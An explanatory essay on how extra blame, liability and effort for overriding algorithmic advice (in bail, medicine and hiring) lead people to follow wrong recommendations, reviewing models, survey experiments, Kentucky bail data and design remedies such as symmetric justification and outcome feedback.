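# Designs that equalize responsibility for following and overriding algorithmic advice

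## Why overriding advice can cost more than following it

Algorithmic decision support is software that estimates a risk or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. In the United States, bail judges receive risk assessments of defendants, doctors receive predicted probabilities of disease, and hiring managers receive pre-employment assessment results. A person makes the final decision partly because someone with other information can catch the software's mistakes. But professionals may feel, and may face, more responsibility for a bad outcome when they override the software than when they follow it. If so, they will leave some of its mistakes uncorrected. Designs that aim to remove this difference in responsibility range from screen layouts to malpractice rules.

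*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses the example of a judge at a bail hearing throughout. Suppose the tool recommends jail, but after questioning the defendant, the judge thinks he would turn up for trial and stay out of trouble. If she releases him and he commits a crime, the file will show that she overruled a warning, whereas if she jails him, nobody will ever learn how he would have behaved outside. She may therefore jail him even though she still believes the tool is wrong.

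Real judges seem to respond to such considerations. Kentucky's judges already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began to recommend that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that the recommendation, apart from the prediction behind it, raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not measure blame, and in her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

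### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

Following means deciding as the tool recommends, and overriding means deciding otherwise. Since the advice may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Rejection error |
| **The advice is wrong** | Compliance error | Correct decision |

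Advice counts as right or wrong based on how the case turns out, or would have turned out, not on whether the advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time. If the tool recommends jail, the judge makes a compliance error by jailing a man who would not have offended, and a rejection error by releasing one who goes on to offend.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking the evidence, produces compliance errors. Algorithm aversion produces rejection errors, because people tend to reject algorithmic advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. Almost anything that makes overriding easier will reduce compliance errors but increase rejection errors, which can make decisions worse overall. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than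 the algorithm when they overrode it. A design therefore has to lead people to override wrong advice more often without rejecting too much good advice.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. If a released defendant offends, there is a record of it, but nothing shows that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Statisticians use the term selective labels for cases like this, where outcomes are observable only for some decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess point to the same pattern in hiring, where a manager who turns down a good applicant never sees how well that person would have performed.

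### What makes the two choices unequal

Responsibility asymmetry is the extra felt responsibility, blame, liability or effort that comes with overriding advice rather than following it. These four often occur together but need different remedies.

Felt responsibility is the extent to which decision-makers see the outcome as their own doing. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may feel responsible if the algorithm advised doing the test, but think the system failed if it advised skipping it. Blame comes from other people, such as a supervisor, a newspaper or the patient's family, and need not match what the doctor feels. Liability is legal responsibility, which has its own rules of proof. McLaughlin and Spiess note that American doctors whose procedure has caused harm need to show that they did not deviate from accepted norms of practice, and that departing from an algorithmic standard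 is likely to draw extra scrutiny if the outcome is bad.

Unlike the other three, effort burdens the person whether or not anything goes wrong. In many systems the recommendation is the default, meaning it takes effect, or counts as normal, if the person does nothing further. Following it then takes one click, while overriding it requires filling out a form, giving a reason and perhaps calling a superior.

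### A model of the reluctant overrider

McLaughlin and Spiess describe the judge's problem with a small mathematical model. (The formulas below follow the paper's January 2024 text; the *Jann Spiess* page on RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists an October 2025 revision.) A person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant or testing a patient, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or not testing the patient. A case is good if the risky action would have been best, and bad if the safe action would have been. The person and the tool each have some information that the other lacks.

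Two mistakes are possible. Playing safe in a good case costs c_I, and taking the risk in a bad case costs c_II. Write p for the probability, as the person sees it, that the case is bad. Taking the risk then has an expected loss of p × c_II, and playing safe an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_I. The risk is worth taking as long as the former is no larger than the latter, which works out as

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

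If both mistakes cost 1, the threshold is 0.50: the judge should release whenever she thinks trouble no more likely than not.

Now the tool recommends the safe action. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a person who takes the risk anyway, and turns out to be wrong, suffers an extra loss on top of c_II. They write it as Δ_II; call it D. Nobody else bears D. The defendant's new crime does the same harm to the public whatever the tool recommended, and only the judge's own position is worse. Her expected loss from taking the risk is now p × (c_II + D), and she takes it only if

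p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + D).

When all three quantities equal 1, the threshold for jailing a defendant falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. A judge who puts the chance of trouble at 40 percent therefore jails a defendant he ought to release.

The probability p already includes what the judge has learned from the tool. If she would have said 30 percent on her own and the recommendation moved her to 40, this is the intended effect of the tool. A recommendation changes both what a person believes and, through D, how sure the person must be before acting on that belief. Only the second change is the asymmetry, so a high rate of agreement with a tool does not by itself show a problem.

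One of the paper's examples shows roughly how large the effect is. The person and the tool each see a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the case is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends the safe action when its own number is above one half. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and there is no extra loss, 1,000 safe recommendations lead to about 63 compliance errors and 63 rejection errors (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas, here and below). With an extra loss of D = 1, the person overrides in 167 cases instead of 250. Rejection errors fall to 28 but compliance errors rise to 111, so the total rises from 125 to 139, although anyone who looked only at failed overrides would think that decisions had improved.

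McLaughlin and Spiess prove several general results about the extra loss D. If the tool's rule stays fixed, raising D never makes people follow the tool less, and it never reduces the harm done. People who are certain of the answer ignore D because they have no chance of incurring it. The distortion is greatest in hard, noisy cases, where some error is likely whatever one does. As D grows without limit, wrong overrides disappear, since people go against the tool only when they are sure. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. This can happen when D is very high and the tool has much less information than the person, who follows it anyway.

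Results like that last one matter because people and algorithms often do not work well together. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 studies in which the person assisted by an algorithm beat both the unassisted person and the algorithm alone in only 16. Responsibility is one of several possible reasons, and the review does not isolate its effect.

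The model does not depend on where D comes from. Fear of an audit would produce it, and so would loss aversion. If people take the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses relative to it λ times as strongly as gains, then D equals (λ − 1) × c_II. Someone with λ = 2 therefore behaves exactly like the judge with D = 1 above. D can also vary over time for the same person. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote and returned to normal shortly afterwards, as one would expect if D rises with public scrutiny.

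When the tool recommends the risky action, the same logic raises the threshold for playing safe. Playing safe is now the override, so it carries an extra loss in a good case. With every quantity equal to 1, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the tool advises against a test, a doctor will therefore skip it even when she thinks disease is somewhat more likely than not. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this effect to be weaker in practice because an unnecessary test rarely leads to an outcry or a lawsuit.

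### What it would mean to equalize

Based on the model, a design could be said to equalize responsibility if it returns the threshold to c_I / (c_I + c_II), the value implied by the real costs of the two mistakes. This definition is stricter than the usual sense of "equalize," which suggests treating following and overriding alike. A designer who aims for equal treatment can miss that threshold.

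The surest way to restore the threshold is to remove D. That works for any values of c_I and c_II, so nobody needs to know them.

A common alternative is to leave D in place and add a matching penalty for wrong following, so that people answer for both kinds of error. McLaughlin and Spiess do not analyze this as a remedy, but their model extends to it easily (the extension and its figures are own arithmetic). After a safe recommendation, wrong following means playing safe in a good case, so that mistake now costs c_I + D. The threshold becomes

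(c_I + D) / (c_I + c_II + 2D).

With all three equal to 1, this gives 0.50, as it should. But the two mistakes can have different costs. In a hiring example in their companion paper, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a good worker brings in 1, a bad one brings in 0, and hiring has a fixed cost. If that cost is 0.75, a bad hire loses 0.75 and a missed good hire forgoes 0.25, a ratio of three to one. Scaled up to c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, these costs make the right threshold 0.25, so the manager should hire only if the chance of a bad worker is at most one in four. The one-sided penalty D = 1 lowers the threshold to 0.20, so the manager follows "do not hire" advice somewhat too often. Equal penalties raise it to 0.33, so the manager overrides that advice too often.

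Equal penalties can do more harm than the one-sided penalty they are meant to correct. In the random-number example, with these costs, 1,000 safe recommendations lead to a total loss of 187.5 at the right threshold, 190 under the one-sided penalty and 194.4 under equal penalties. These differences are small, but equal penalties add nearly three times as much avoidable loss as the one-sided penalty does.

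A flat penalty on every error causes this problem by making the errors look more alike than they are. As D grows, the threshold under equal penalties moves toward 0.50 whatever the stakes. This happens after both risky and safe recommendations, so in the hiring case the manager also becomes too ready to follow advice to hire. In a sense the asymmetry has gone, because the manager now applies the same threshold whichever way the tool points, but that threshold is wrong.

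Penalties proportional to the real losses avoid this. If wrong overriding adds a penalty of 1 to a loss of 3, wrong following should add a penalty of one third to a loss of 1. The threshold is then (4/3) / (4/3 + 4), which is 0.25 again. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same condition for a related purpose, calling a risk score "recommendation-neutral" when the extra losses for the two errors have the same ratio as the losses themselves.

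Unlike the error-based penalty D, the effort of overriding does not depend on the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a flat cost d for any departure from the advice, right or wrong. After a safe recommendation, this makes the threshold (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). With both mistakes costing 1 and d = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If following takes the same effort as overriding, the effort cancels out of the comparison, whatever the costs of the mistakes. Only the difference in effort matters, so a form that takes five minutes for overriding and one for following leaves four minutes' worth of asymmetry. If d is larger than c_I, the person follows the advice even when certain that it is wrong, which never happens with D.

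The table gathers the thresholds that apply after a safe recommendation. All are own arithmetic from the formulas above.

| What the person faces | Threshold if c_I = 1, c_II = 1 | Threshold if c_I = 1, c_II = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the real losses | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Extra loss of 1 for wrong overriding | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Extra loss of 1 for wrong overriding and 1 for wrong following | 0.50 | 0.33 |
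| Extra losses in proportion to the real ones | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Effort of 0.2 for overriding only | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Effort of 0.2 for either choice | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In Albright's account of Kentucky, the asymmetry seems to come less from extra blame for overriding than from reduced blame for following, since part of the blame for a bad release passes to the designer of the recommendation. Suppose that wrongful release and wrongful detention each carry a loss of 1, and that half of the judge's loss passes to the designer when she follows advice to release. Her threshold for release then rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Reducing the blame for wrong overrides would help here only if it were reduced by the same proportion. Otherwise, the remedy is to hold people fully responsible for the advice they follow. An institution therefore needs to know whether it is adding blame for overriding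 or reducing blame for following.

### When the extra cost does some good

In the model, a manager who penalizes overrides more heavily because the tool has a good record counts that record twice. A person who knows that the tool is usually right has already moved p a long way toward the tool's view, so the extra penalty pushes them to defer more than the record supports.

The objection is stronger when people misjudge. The model assumes that they understand what the recommendation implies and that, apart from D, they weigh the two mistakes as the institution would. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if people weigh the mistakes differently from the start, recommendation dependence may improve decisions. Suppose a bad release should have a weight of 2 and a needless jailing a weight of 1, but a judge gives both a weight of 1. The right threshold is then 0.33 and the judge's own is 0.50,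 but a D of 1 happens to lower hers to 0.33 (own arithmetic), so removing the asymmetry would make her decisions worse. The same is largely true of people with a strong algorithm aversion, and of judges like those Angelova and colleagues studied, most of whom made overrides no better than random.

The case for equalizing therefore depends on whether the people who override have something to contribute and whether D discourages them from contributing it. The proposed remedies act on different parts of the decision-maker's calculation. Active choice targets the difference in effort by using an interface with no preselected option, so that accepting takes as deliberate an act as overriding. Symmetric justification requires reasons for both following and overriding, whereas the more usual one-sided justification requires them only for overriding. In a second-opinion workflow, the person records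 a judgment before seeing the tool's output. A related approach withholds the recommendation in some cases, which in McLaughlin and Spiess's model can leave the person with nothing to deviate from, so that D does not apply. Outcome feedback tells decision-makers how their followed and overridden cases turned out, so that compliance errors no longer escape consequences merely because nobody sees them. Changes to liability, records and supervision alter the penalties themselves, by lowering the one for wrongly overriding or adding one for wrongly following.

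## Finding out where the extra responsibility comes from

A hospital that wants its doctors to override bad advice more often might redesign the screen so that accepting a recommendation takes as many clicks as rejecting it. But if the doctors follow bad advice because a committee reviews every override, the new screen will do little except slow everyone down. The first step is to find out which burdens differ between following and overriding advice. Five checks can identify most of them.

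1. List everyone who must give reasons, for which decisions and to whom. The written rules are only a start. If a doctor who went against the tool always has to explain herself at the morning meeting, that belongs on the list too.
2. Run the same test cases through the system twice, once following and once overriding, and count the clicks, text fields, sign-offs and minutes. Waiting counts: a superior who takes a quarter of an hour to countersign may deter people more than a long form does.
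3. Go through recent audits, complaints and incident reviews, and note each time whether the person had followed or overridden the tool.
4. Ask staff how responsible they would feel for a bad outcome after following and after overriding, and separately what blame and legal trouble they would expect.
5. Give short written cases, known as vignettes, to the people who judge the staff, such as supervisors, insurers or potential jurors. The versions should differ only in whether the person followed or overrode.

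The audit figures need to be converted into the rate at which each kind of mistake is reviewed. If reviewers open the file on half of all failed overrides but on only one in twenty cases in which someone followed wrong advice, a failed override carries ten times the expected penalty, even if reviewers react to both mistakes in the same way (own arithmetic). This gap can arise unintentionally. For example, when a court office reviews only released defendants who reoffend, the cases it sees where the tool recommended jail include the failed overrides but none in which someone wrongly followed the advice.

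Records of cases with an obvious fault, such as a dose recommendation that used another patient's weight, can also help to tell effort from fear of blame. If staff noticed the fault and followed the tool anyway, the form or the sign-off is the more likely cause, because in McLaughlin and Spiess's model only effort can deter people from overriding a tool when they are certain it has erred.

### Asking staff, and comparing their answers with what they do

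Researchers can ask doctors how far harm to a patient would be their own doing if they had followed the tool, and then if they had overridden it. The difference between the two answers measures the asymmetry in felt responsibility, so high scores on both do not indicate one. This is more useful than asking doctors whether they feel responsible for their decisions, because almost all of them will say yes.

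What people say about their part in a decision can also differ from the part they play. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate three quantities. Theoretical responsibility is the share of the outcome that a perfectly rational person would contribute, given how accurate she and the system are. Measured responsibility is the share that people contribute in practice, and subjective responsibility is how they rate their own contribution. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, they calculate the first two as

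responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how hard they are to predict. H(X | Y) is how hard they remain to predict for someone who knows what the system advised. A person who always follows scores 0, and a person whose actions bear no relation to the advice scores 1.

An organization could calculate this score from its logs. If a tool recommends release in half of all cases and a judge follows it 90 percent of the time whatever it recommends, her score is 0.47. If she follows it 99 percent of the time, her score is 0.08 (own arithmetic). The score does not measure whether her overrides were good, and overriding at random would raise it. A judge who would have reached the same decisions without the tool scores as low as one who copies it.

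In the first of Douer and Meyer's experiments, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, and a red or green square showed them the system's classification. When inspectors who were poor at the task worked with an accurate system, their measured responsibility was 46 percent, while the theoretical optimum was 12 percent. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the system. In the other three combinations of accurate and less accurate people and systems, measured responsibility was within 13 percentage points of the optimum. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did and with how they rated their own contribution.

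Participants were rating their contribution, in a game where a mistake lost them a point or two. For one item, they rated whether they could have done as well without the system. People may feel responsibility differently when someone else could be harmed. A doctor who discharges a patient on the tool's advice may have contributed almost nothing to the decision and still feel responsible for the result. If staff rarely depart from the tool but already feel fully responsible for what follows, telling them that they answer for advice they follow will add nothing. They may be following it because they lack the time or information to disagree. If they regard advice they follow as the system's decision, the same message may be what they need.

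### What jurors and medical experts make of an override

The most direct evidence on legal blame comes from one vignette, which two teams have used. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a survey that asked American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose, and in all four versions the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In March 2020, 2,060 people completed the survey, and 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks.

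Because the outcome is always harmful, the experiment in effect compares compliance errors, in which the doctor takes bad advice, with rejection errors, in which the doctor turns down good advice. Tobia and colleagues interpret it the same way.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals in 2023 and 2024. They added physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American jurors weigh testimony from experts hired by the two sides.

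| Who rated the doctor | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The lower figure fits its confidence intervals.)

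After standard advice, every group thought worse of the doctor who overrode it. In the newer American sample, the gap was 0.71 points. After nonstandard advice, it was 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Overriding the tool counts against a doctor even when the advice is unusual. A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the tool and normal practice, while one who rejects nonstandard advice departs from the tool but returns to normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In the newer American sample, having the tool's backing improved judgments of the doctor by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose improved them by 0.29 (own arithmetic from the published means, here and below). After standard advice, the two effects add up to the 0.71 gap between following and rejecting the advice. After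 nonstandard advice, they work against each other and nearly cancel. The corresponding averages are 0.50 and 0.22 for the German physicians, and about 0.2 and 0.3 for the German lay sample. A hospital that found this pattern among its own reviewers would have two problems, and changing the tool would not solve the one that comes from custom.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings after nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test counted two groups as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. That is about 0.8 points in the American sample, which is more than the difference they treat as real after standard advice. Their 90 percent confidence interval is more informative. It runs from 0.1 points in favor of the doctor who overrode to 0.36 points in favor of the one who followed.

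The size of the effect is also less settled than its direction. In 2020 the gap was 1.90 points after standard advice and 0.54 after nonstandard advice, both statistically significant. The American gaps in the newer survey are less than half as large. The two surveys used different recruitment companies and worded the question differently, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that attitudes to medical AI have changed.

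Neither study included a doctor who had received no AI advice, so the ratings cannot show whether overriding the advice increases blame or following it reduces blame. These two explanations call for different remedies. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. Even the lowest-rated decision in the newer American sample scored 4.74, above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody knows how large a gap in ratings would change a jury's decision. Tobia and colleagues note that only a fraction of malpractice suits reach a jury.

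A vignette that begins with an injured patient also leaves out how likely the injury was. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor whose patient comes to harm has a 30 percent chance of being liable if she followed the tool and a 40 percent chance if she overrode it. She is confident that the advice is wrong and that overriding it would cut the chance of harm from 10 percent to 5. Her overall risk of liability is 3 percent if she follows the advice and 2 percent if she overrides it. She therefore has a legal reason to override, even though the law in this example treats a failed override more harshly. The staff survey can test whether doctors see it that way. Tacconelli and colleagues add that malpractice norms may reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, insurers and professional guidance, so a doctor may face a rule against overriding that no jury would have required.

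### What the public makes of a judge's override

When the decision-maker is a judge, the expected pattern does not appear. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two preregistered survey experiments, recording their hypotheses before analyzing the data. In every version of the story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The versions differ in whether the judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and in whether the advice is to grant probation or to imprison the man.

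The researchers predicted that people would blame a judge less if he agreed with the algorithm and more if he disagreed. In the first experiment, which pooled two American samples, respondents blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when he decided alone. The increase was 9 percent of the scale when he had followed the algorithm and 6 percent when he had overridden it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The algorithm's advice had no more effect than a probation officer's. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. In the second experiment, with a new sample, neither kind of advice had a significant effect.

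These averages hide some disagreement among respondents. Those who trusted experts most put about 33 percent more blame on a judge who overrode the algorithm than those who trusted experts least did. Others blamed the judge for following it, because they thought he had handed over a decision that was his to make. One wrote that judges "hold the office". An organization may therefore get a different answer from a review board of specialists than from the public, so it should survey whichever group will judge its staff.

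The two kinds of vignette also came with different questions. Jurors in the cancer case judged whether other careful doctors could have made the same choice, and advice from an approved system is evidence about that. Ozer and colleagues asked how much the judge was to blame for a death, and they tested only a wrongful release, not a needless jailing.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured punishment with real money instead of ratings. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice to choose one option or the other, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then considered every combination of advice and choice. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point spent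 took three from the decision-maker.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 1.07 points less (4.34) if the person had followed selfish advice, and 0.71 points more (6.12) if the person had ignored advice to share. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a human. When people shared the money, evaluators spent half a point more on punishing those who had ignored selfish advice than those who had followed advice to share. The gap was much larger, at 1.78 points, when people kept the money. Leib and colleagues conclude that evaluators were doing more than penalizing disagreement with the advice.

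Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, where the decision-maker bears all of it, to 100, where the adviser does. The average was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for GPT-4 when the decision-maker followed selfish advice, and 16 or 17 for either adviser when the decision-maker rejected advice to share. Evaluators shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI, but they did not adjust their punishment to match.

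However, the experiment concerns selfishness, and a doctor who overrides a tool for her patient's sake is not ignoring a moral appeal. Evaluators also saw all the combinations side by side, which may have drawn attention to the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that following advice can reduce blame, and overriding it can add blame, than of how large either effect would be in a clinic or a court. As for self-blame, Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one. Because that finding only compares sources of advice, the staff survey has to include a direct question about whether people blame themselves more after a failed override than after a compliance error.

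An organization that writes its own vignettes can combine these designs. It should keep the action and the outcome fixed and change only the recommendation, as Ozer and colleagues did, so that the effect of departing from the tool is not confused with the effect of departing from normal practice. It should include a version without advice, to distinguish extra blame for overriding the tool from protection for following it. It could also add a version in which the override turns out well, since staff may face questions even then. If each reader sees only one version, detecting a gap of half a standard deviation with 80 percent power takes about 63 readers per version, and detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390 (own arithmetic). Few hospitals have that many reviewers, so most may have to pool their surveys or show each reader several versions, in which case some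 readers will guess the purpose.

### What Kentucky's judges did

Vignettes record what observers say about invented cases. Albright's study of Kentucky's bail courts examines judges' actual decisions, but it provides less evidence about the reasons for them.

Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant on a twelve-question checklist. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, an officer described the case to a judge over the phone. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

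The law, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges had to give the officer a reason only if they overrode the recommendation, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law recommended release without money bail in about 90 percent of cases, while judges had previously granted it in only about a third.

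Albright mainly compares defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14, on either side of the cut-off, who posed nearly the same risk. After the law, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of that gap had other causes, because the judge heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and felony records were more common among defendants who scored 14. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges granted such release in 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

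One complication remained. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may reflect judges hearing the level for the first time. To check this, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the rest gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points, hence the 30 to 40 percent in the April 2025 version of the paper. (McKay's figure of 50 percent comes from the September 2024 version and describes the effect of the legislation as a whole.)

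A second check used people facing misdemeanor charges who had scored zero. Any judge could see that they posed little risk, so the words "low risk" gave judges no new information. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright compared two explanations. If recommendations only inform judges about risk, this one should have had no effect, because judges already had the predictions. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face for some mistakes, leniency should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk defendants, which is what happened. The result is strong evidence against the first explanation, but it does not establish the second, since the court data don't include complaints, reprimands or lost elections. Judges may have released more people because the legislature had told them what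 it wanted, and they thought it had the right to decide. In the model, such judges would have weighed the two mistakes differently with no change in blame. Having to state even a brief reason may also have nudged some judges toward agreeing with the recommendation.

Albright supports the blame explanation with examples from elsewhere. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. New York judges told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites Hausman (2024), a study of immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software, though the predictions changed at the same time. These examples, along with the finding that judges follow detention advice more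 closely just before an election, make blame a plausible cause, but none of them measures it in Kentucky.

The survey experiments on judges make the inference less secure. If the public gives no credit for following an algorithm, Kentucky's judges were either responding to something else or wrongly expecting voters to blame them less. They may also have cared more about newspapers and political opponents than about the average survey respondent. An organization can check for a similar mismatch between expected and actual blame by giving staff and reviewers the same vignettes and asking staff to predict the reviewers' answers. If staff expect more blame than reviewers would assign, showing them the reviewers' answers may achieve more than changing the rules.

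### Choosing a remedy that fits the source

The table shows what each finding suggests. Several findings may apply at once, in which case it makes sense to start with the largest gap between following and overriding. The last two rows cover cases where people follow the tool for reasons that equalizing responsibility would not address.

| Source of the difference | What the checks would show | Remedy that could address it |
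|---|---|---|
| Overriding takes more effort | More clicks, sign-offs or waiting; staff follow even when sure that the tool is wrong | Active choice, with the same number of steps either way |
| Only overriding requires reasons | Forms or meetings that apply to overrides alone | Symmetric justification, or no required reasons for either choice |
| Reviewers look mainly at overrides | Higher audit rates for failed overrides than for compliance errors | Audits that sample followed and overridden cases at the same rate |
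| Compliance errors stay invisible | Staff cannot name a case in which they followed wrong advice | Outcome feedback on followed cases, where outcomes exist |
| Staff regard followed advice as the tool's decision | Lower felt responsibility after following than after overriding | Second-opinion workflow, so that staff commit to a judgment of their own first |
| The recommendation itself makes one option feel like a deviation | Staff decide differently when they see only the risk estimate | Withholding the recommendation in some cases |
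| Observers blame failed overrides more | Lower ratings for overriding than for deciding without advice | Changes to liability rules and supervision that protect reasonable overrides |
| Observers excuse those who follow | Higher ratings for following than for deciding without advice | Full responsibility for followed advice |
| Staff expect blame that nobody would assign | Staff predict harsher ratings than reviewers give | Showing staff how reviewers judged the same cases |
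| The override breaks with normal practice | The gap disappears when the tool recommends something unusual | Clearer professional guidance on when to depart from normal practice |
| Staff simply believe the tool | No gap in effort, blame or felt responsibility | Better information about when the tool errs |

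## Deciding what counts as an improvement and how to test for it

Once an organization has chosen a remedy, it has to decide what result would show that it worked. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it can rise while decisions get worse. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm with those whose overrides did harm. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants.

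In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, helpful and harmful overrides nearly cancelled out. Each of 1,083 participants made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Participants saw only the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. In one version, the algorithm made the best recommendations it could on its own and was right about 19 of the 25 applicants, or 76 percent. Participants overrode 19.7 percent of its recommendations and made 76.2 percent of their decisions correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed it. These figures imply that they overrode about 41 percent of the wrong recommendations and 13 percent of the right ones (own arithmetic). Because right recommendations were about three times as common as wrong ones, the gains and losses were nearly equal.

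### Two shares to report together

A test of a redesign therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong advice that people override, which rises as compliance errors fall, and the share of right advice that they override, which rises with rejection errors. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it can stay flat either when the redesign does nothing or when it prevents one kind of error but causes as many of the other. Yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies report only whether a person with the tool does better than the person alone.

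Published figures that look like these two shares can measure something different. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance on advice. Many experiments record a first judgment before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. This measure leaves out a doctor who first makes the same mistake as the tool and then follows its advice, although she has made a compliance error.

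The choice of denominator also affects how large an error rate looks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure may understate how readily the teams accepted wrong advice, because in many of those cases the AI may also have been right and could not have misled them. If the AI was wrong in 5 percent of those cases, for example, the teams accepted about a third of its wrong answers (own arithmetic).

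### The break-even rule

Suppose that each decision has only two options, so that overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision. Write a for the share of recommendations that are right, w for the share of wrong advice overridden and r for the share of right advice overridden. A compliance error costs K_c and a rejection error costs K_r. The average loss per case is then

(1 − a) × (1 − w) × K_c + a × r × K_r.

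A redesign changes w and r but leaves the tool's accuracy alone. If w rises by Δw and r rises by Δr, the redesign reduces the loss only if

(1 − a) × Δw × K_c > a × Δr × K_r,

or, after rearranging, if

Δw / Δr > [a / (1 − a)] × (K_r / K_c).

When the tool is right 90 percent of the time and overriding right advice does as much harm as following wrong advice, the right-hand side is nine. A redesign then helps only if the share of wrong advice that people override rises by more than nine percentage points for each point rise in the share of right advice they override. A redesign that only makes people more contrary raises both shares equally, so if the two errors are equally harmful, it helps only when the tool is wrong more often than right.

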